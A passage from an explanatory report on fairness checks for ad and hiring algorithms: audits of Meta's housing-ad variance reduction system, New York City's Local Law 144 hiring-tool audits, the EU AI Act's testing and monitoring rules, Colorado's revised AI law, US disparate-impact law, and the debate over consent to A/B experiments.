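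The researchers also tested the system by running the same advertisement with and without it, 36 times in all. To switch it on, they labelled advertisements for things like golf, hair products and university courses as housing. In all 18 tests of race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. However, the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected advertisements. That makes the corrected advertisements look close to the target almost by definition. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that the system made audiences more alike than that it brought them to the right mix.

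On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people with the system switched on, and reaching each thousand people cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less, which is levelling down. Each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of only $20, so the effect on large campaigns may differ. Still, these losses seem avoidable, because the researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

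Meta also promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to go further than the settlement required by extending the system to employment and credit advertisements, which had no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of its audience. The share was 55–60% with an employment or credit label and 60–65% with no correction. The test used only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction to the advertisements that nobody was checking.

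The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, ending both the targets and the court's oversight. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, and the latest runs to August 2024. The public therefore has no verified figures for the settlement's last two years.

The settlement specified the measure, the threshold and the window unusually well, and a court could enforce it. Its weakness was the choice of measure. A better agreement would have counted people instead of impressions, given more weight to large advertisements and limited how far total reach could fall.

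### Hiring-tool audits in New York City

Few laws set precise requirements for fairness checks. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent audit before an employer uses certain automated tools to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

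impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. Many auditors compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths" guideline in federal employment law. If the job-alert application rates were selection rates, the old model would just meet the guideline, at 8.0/10.0 = 0.80, and the new one would fall short, at 8.0/10.6 ≈ 0.75.

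The city prefers historical data, meaning results from using the tool on real applicants. An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data but must explain why and say where it came from. Under the city's guidance, auditors can't guess people's sex or race, so they can't use the name-based and location-based methods that Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn and Meta used.

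Because the audit uses historical data, it checks a deployed system, which is an advantage over a pure development test. But it involves no randomisation, so it can't show whether the tool made hiring more or less equal than the process the tool replaced. The law also covers only people who have applied for a job. It generally doesn't cover a service that recommends openings or a search tool that finds people who haven't applied.

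Compliance appears poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, and outsiders can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

### Testing and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some live tests. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment and the targeting of job advertisements, so it could well cover the job-alert service.

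Article 60 lets companies test such systems on real people before putting them on the market. A company must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, register the test, and normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by another six. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent. The company must tell them the purpose and length of the test, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and that they can leave at any time without giving a reason.

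These rules cover tests before a system reaches the market. An A/B test between two versions of a product already on sale doesn't fit Article 60's wording easily, so ordinary experiments in this field may not need this kind of consent, even when the product is high-risk. After release, Article 72 requires the company to have a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 doesn't define what gap between groups would count as a failure, so the company has to set the thresholds.

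The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III of the Act, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay applies only to Chapter III. Under the amended *Article 113*, most other provisions, including Articles 60, 61 and 72, have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 72 requires companies to monitor compliance with the postponed requirements, so the monitoring duty will probably have little force for hiring systems until December 2027.

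The Omnibus may also make fairness checks easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This weakens an excuse companies often give, that privacy law stops them from learning who belongs to which group.

### Colorado and US discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to complete annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the state scrapped the Act, including the assessments, before it could take effect on 30 June 2026.

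The replacement is narrower and contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies that use automated tools for important decisions about people must instead tell those people and keep records. People who get an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law and that many industries are exempt. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The rights to correction and human review may help someone who suspects a mistake, but a person can't detect a gap between groups from a single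 decision.

Federal law has long offered another route through the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it harms one group much more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

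An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, so workers, tenants and states can still sue. A lawsuit against the software company Workday alleges that its hiring tools discriminate against older applicants. A company that stops measuring gaps between groups because federal agencies are no longer pursuing the issue risks being sued and may leave harm undiscovered.

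### Whether users should consent to experiments

Companies seldom ask users before putting them in an A/B test. US rules on human research mainly cover studies with federal funding, and companies usually rely for consent on a sentence in their terms of service that few people read.

Some of these experiments affect important parts of people's lives. In a study published in *Science* in 2022, researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Stanford and Harvard analysed experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn members over five years. LinkedIn had randomly varied whether it suggested more close or more distant acquaintances as contacts, and this affected who changed jobs. The members did not know they were taking part. Facebook caused an outcry in 2014 when it revealed that it had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds for a week.

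People have a right to decide whether to take part in research, especially when they could lose money or a job because of it. Consent also matters because the company benefits from the results while the users bear the risk.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer objects that this applies a stricter standard to experiments than to ordinary business, a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". A company may give all its users version A, or all of them version B, without asking anybody. If it gives each version to half of its users to find out which is better, people accuse it of treating users as guinea pigs. Yet each user gets a version that the company could have imposed on everyone, she argues, and the company at least learns whether it is doing harm.

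*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In many of the scenarios, from hospital safety to the design of self-driving cars, people thought it acceptable to introduce either policy for everyone but objected to a randomised comparison of the two. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) dispute how common this is. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the two versions in it.

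Meyer's argument is strong when both versions are acceptable. It would be odd to demand consent for a test of two reasonable ways to rank job openings when the company could switch from one to the other overnight. The argument is weaker if the company already has reason to think that one version will hurt some users. If a development test had shown that the new job-alert model gave group B worse openings, a live experiment would give half of that group a model that the company should not give anyone. Consent would not fix that, and the company should improve the model before running the experiment.

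Asking for consent can also weaken the fairness check, making it harder to find harm to a group that the consent rule was meant to protect. Suppose 60% of group A agreed to take part in the job-alert experiment but only 20% of group B did, perhaps because its members had less reason to trust the company. Group B would then have 10,000 users on each model instead of 50,000, and the power to detect the 0.6-point effect gap would fall from about 90% to about a third. The people who agreed might also differ from the rest of their group.

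For most product experiments, a better arrangement is to tell users plainly that the company runs them, let people opt out, and have someone outside the product team review any test that could affect jobs, health or money. Asking each user for consent is worth the effort when a test could do serious harm that the company can't easily reverse.
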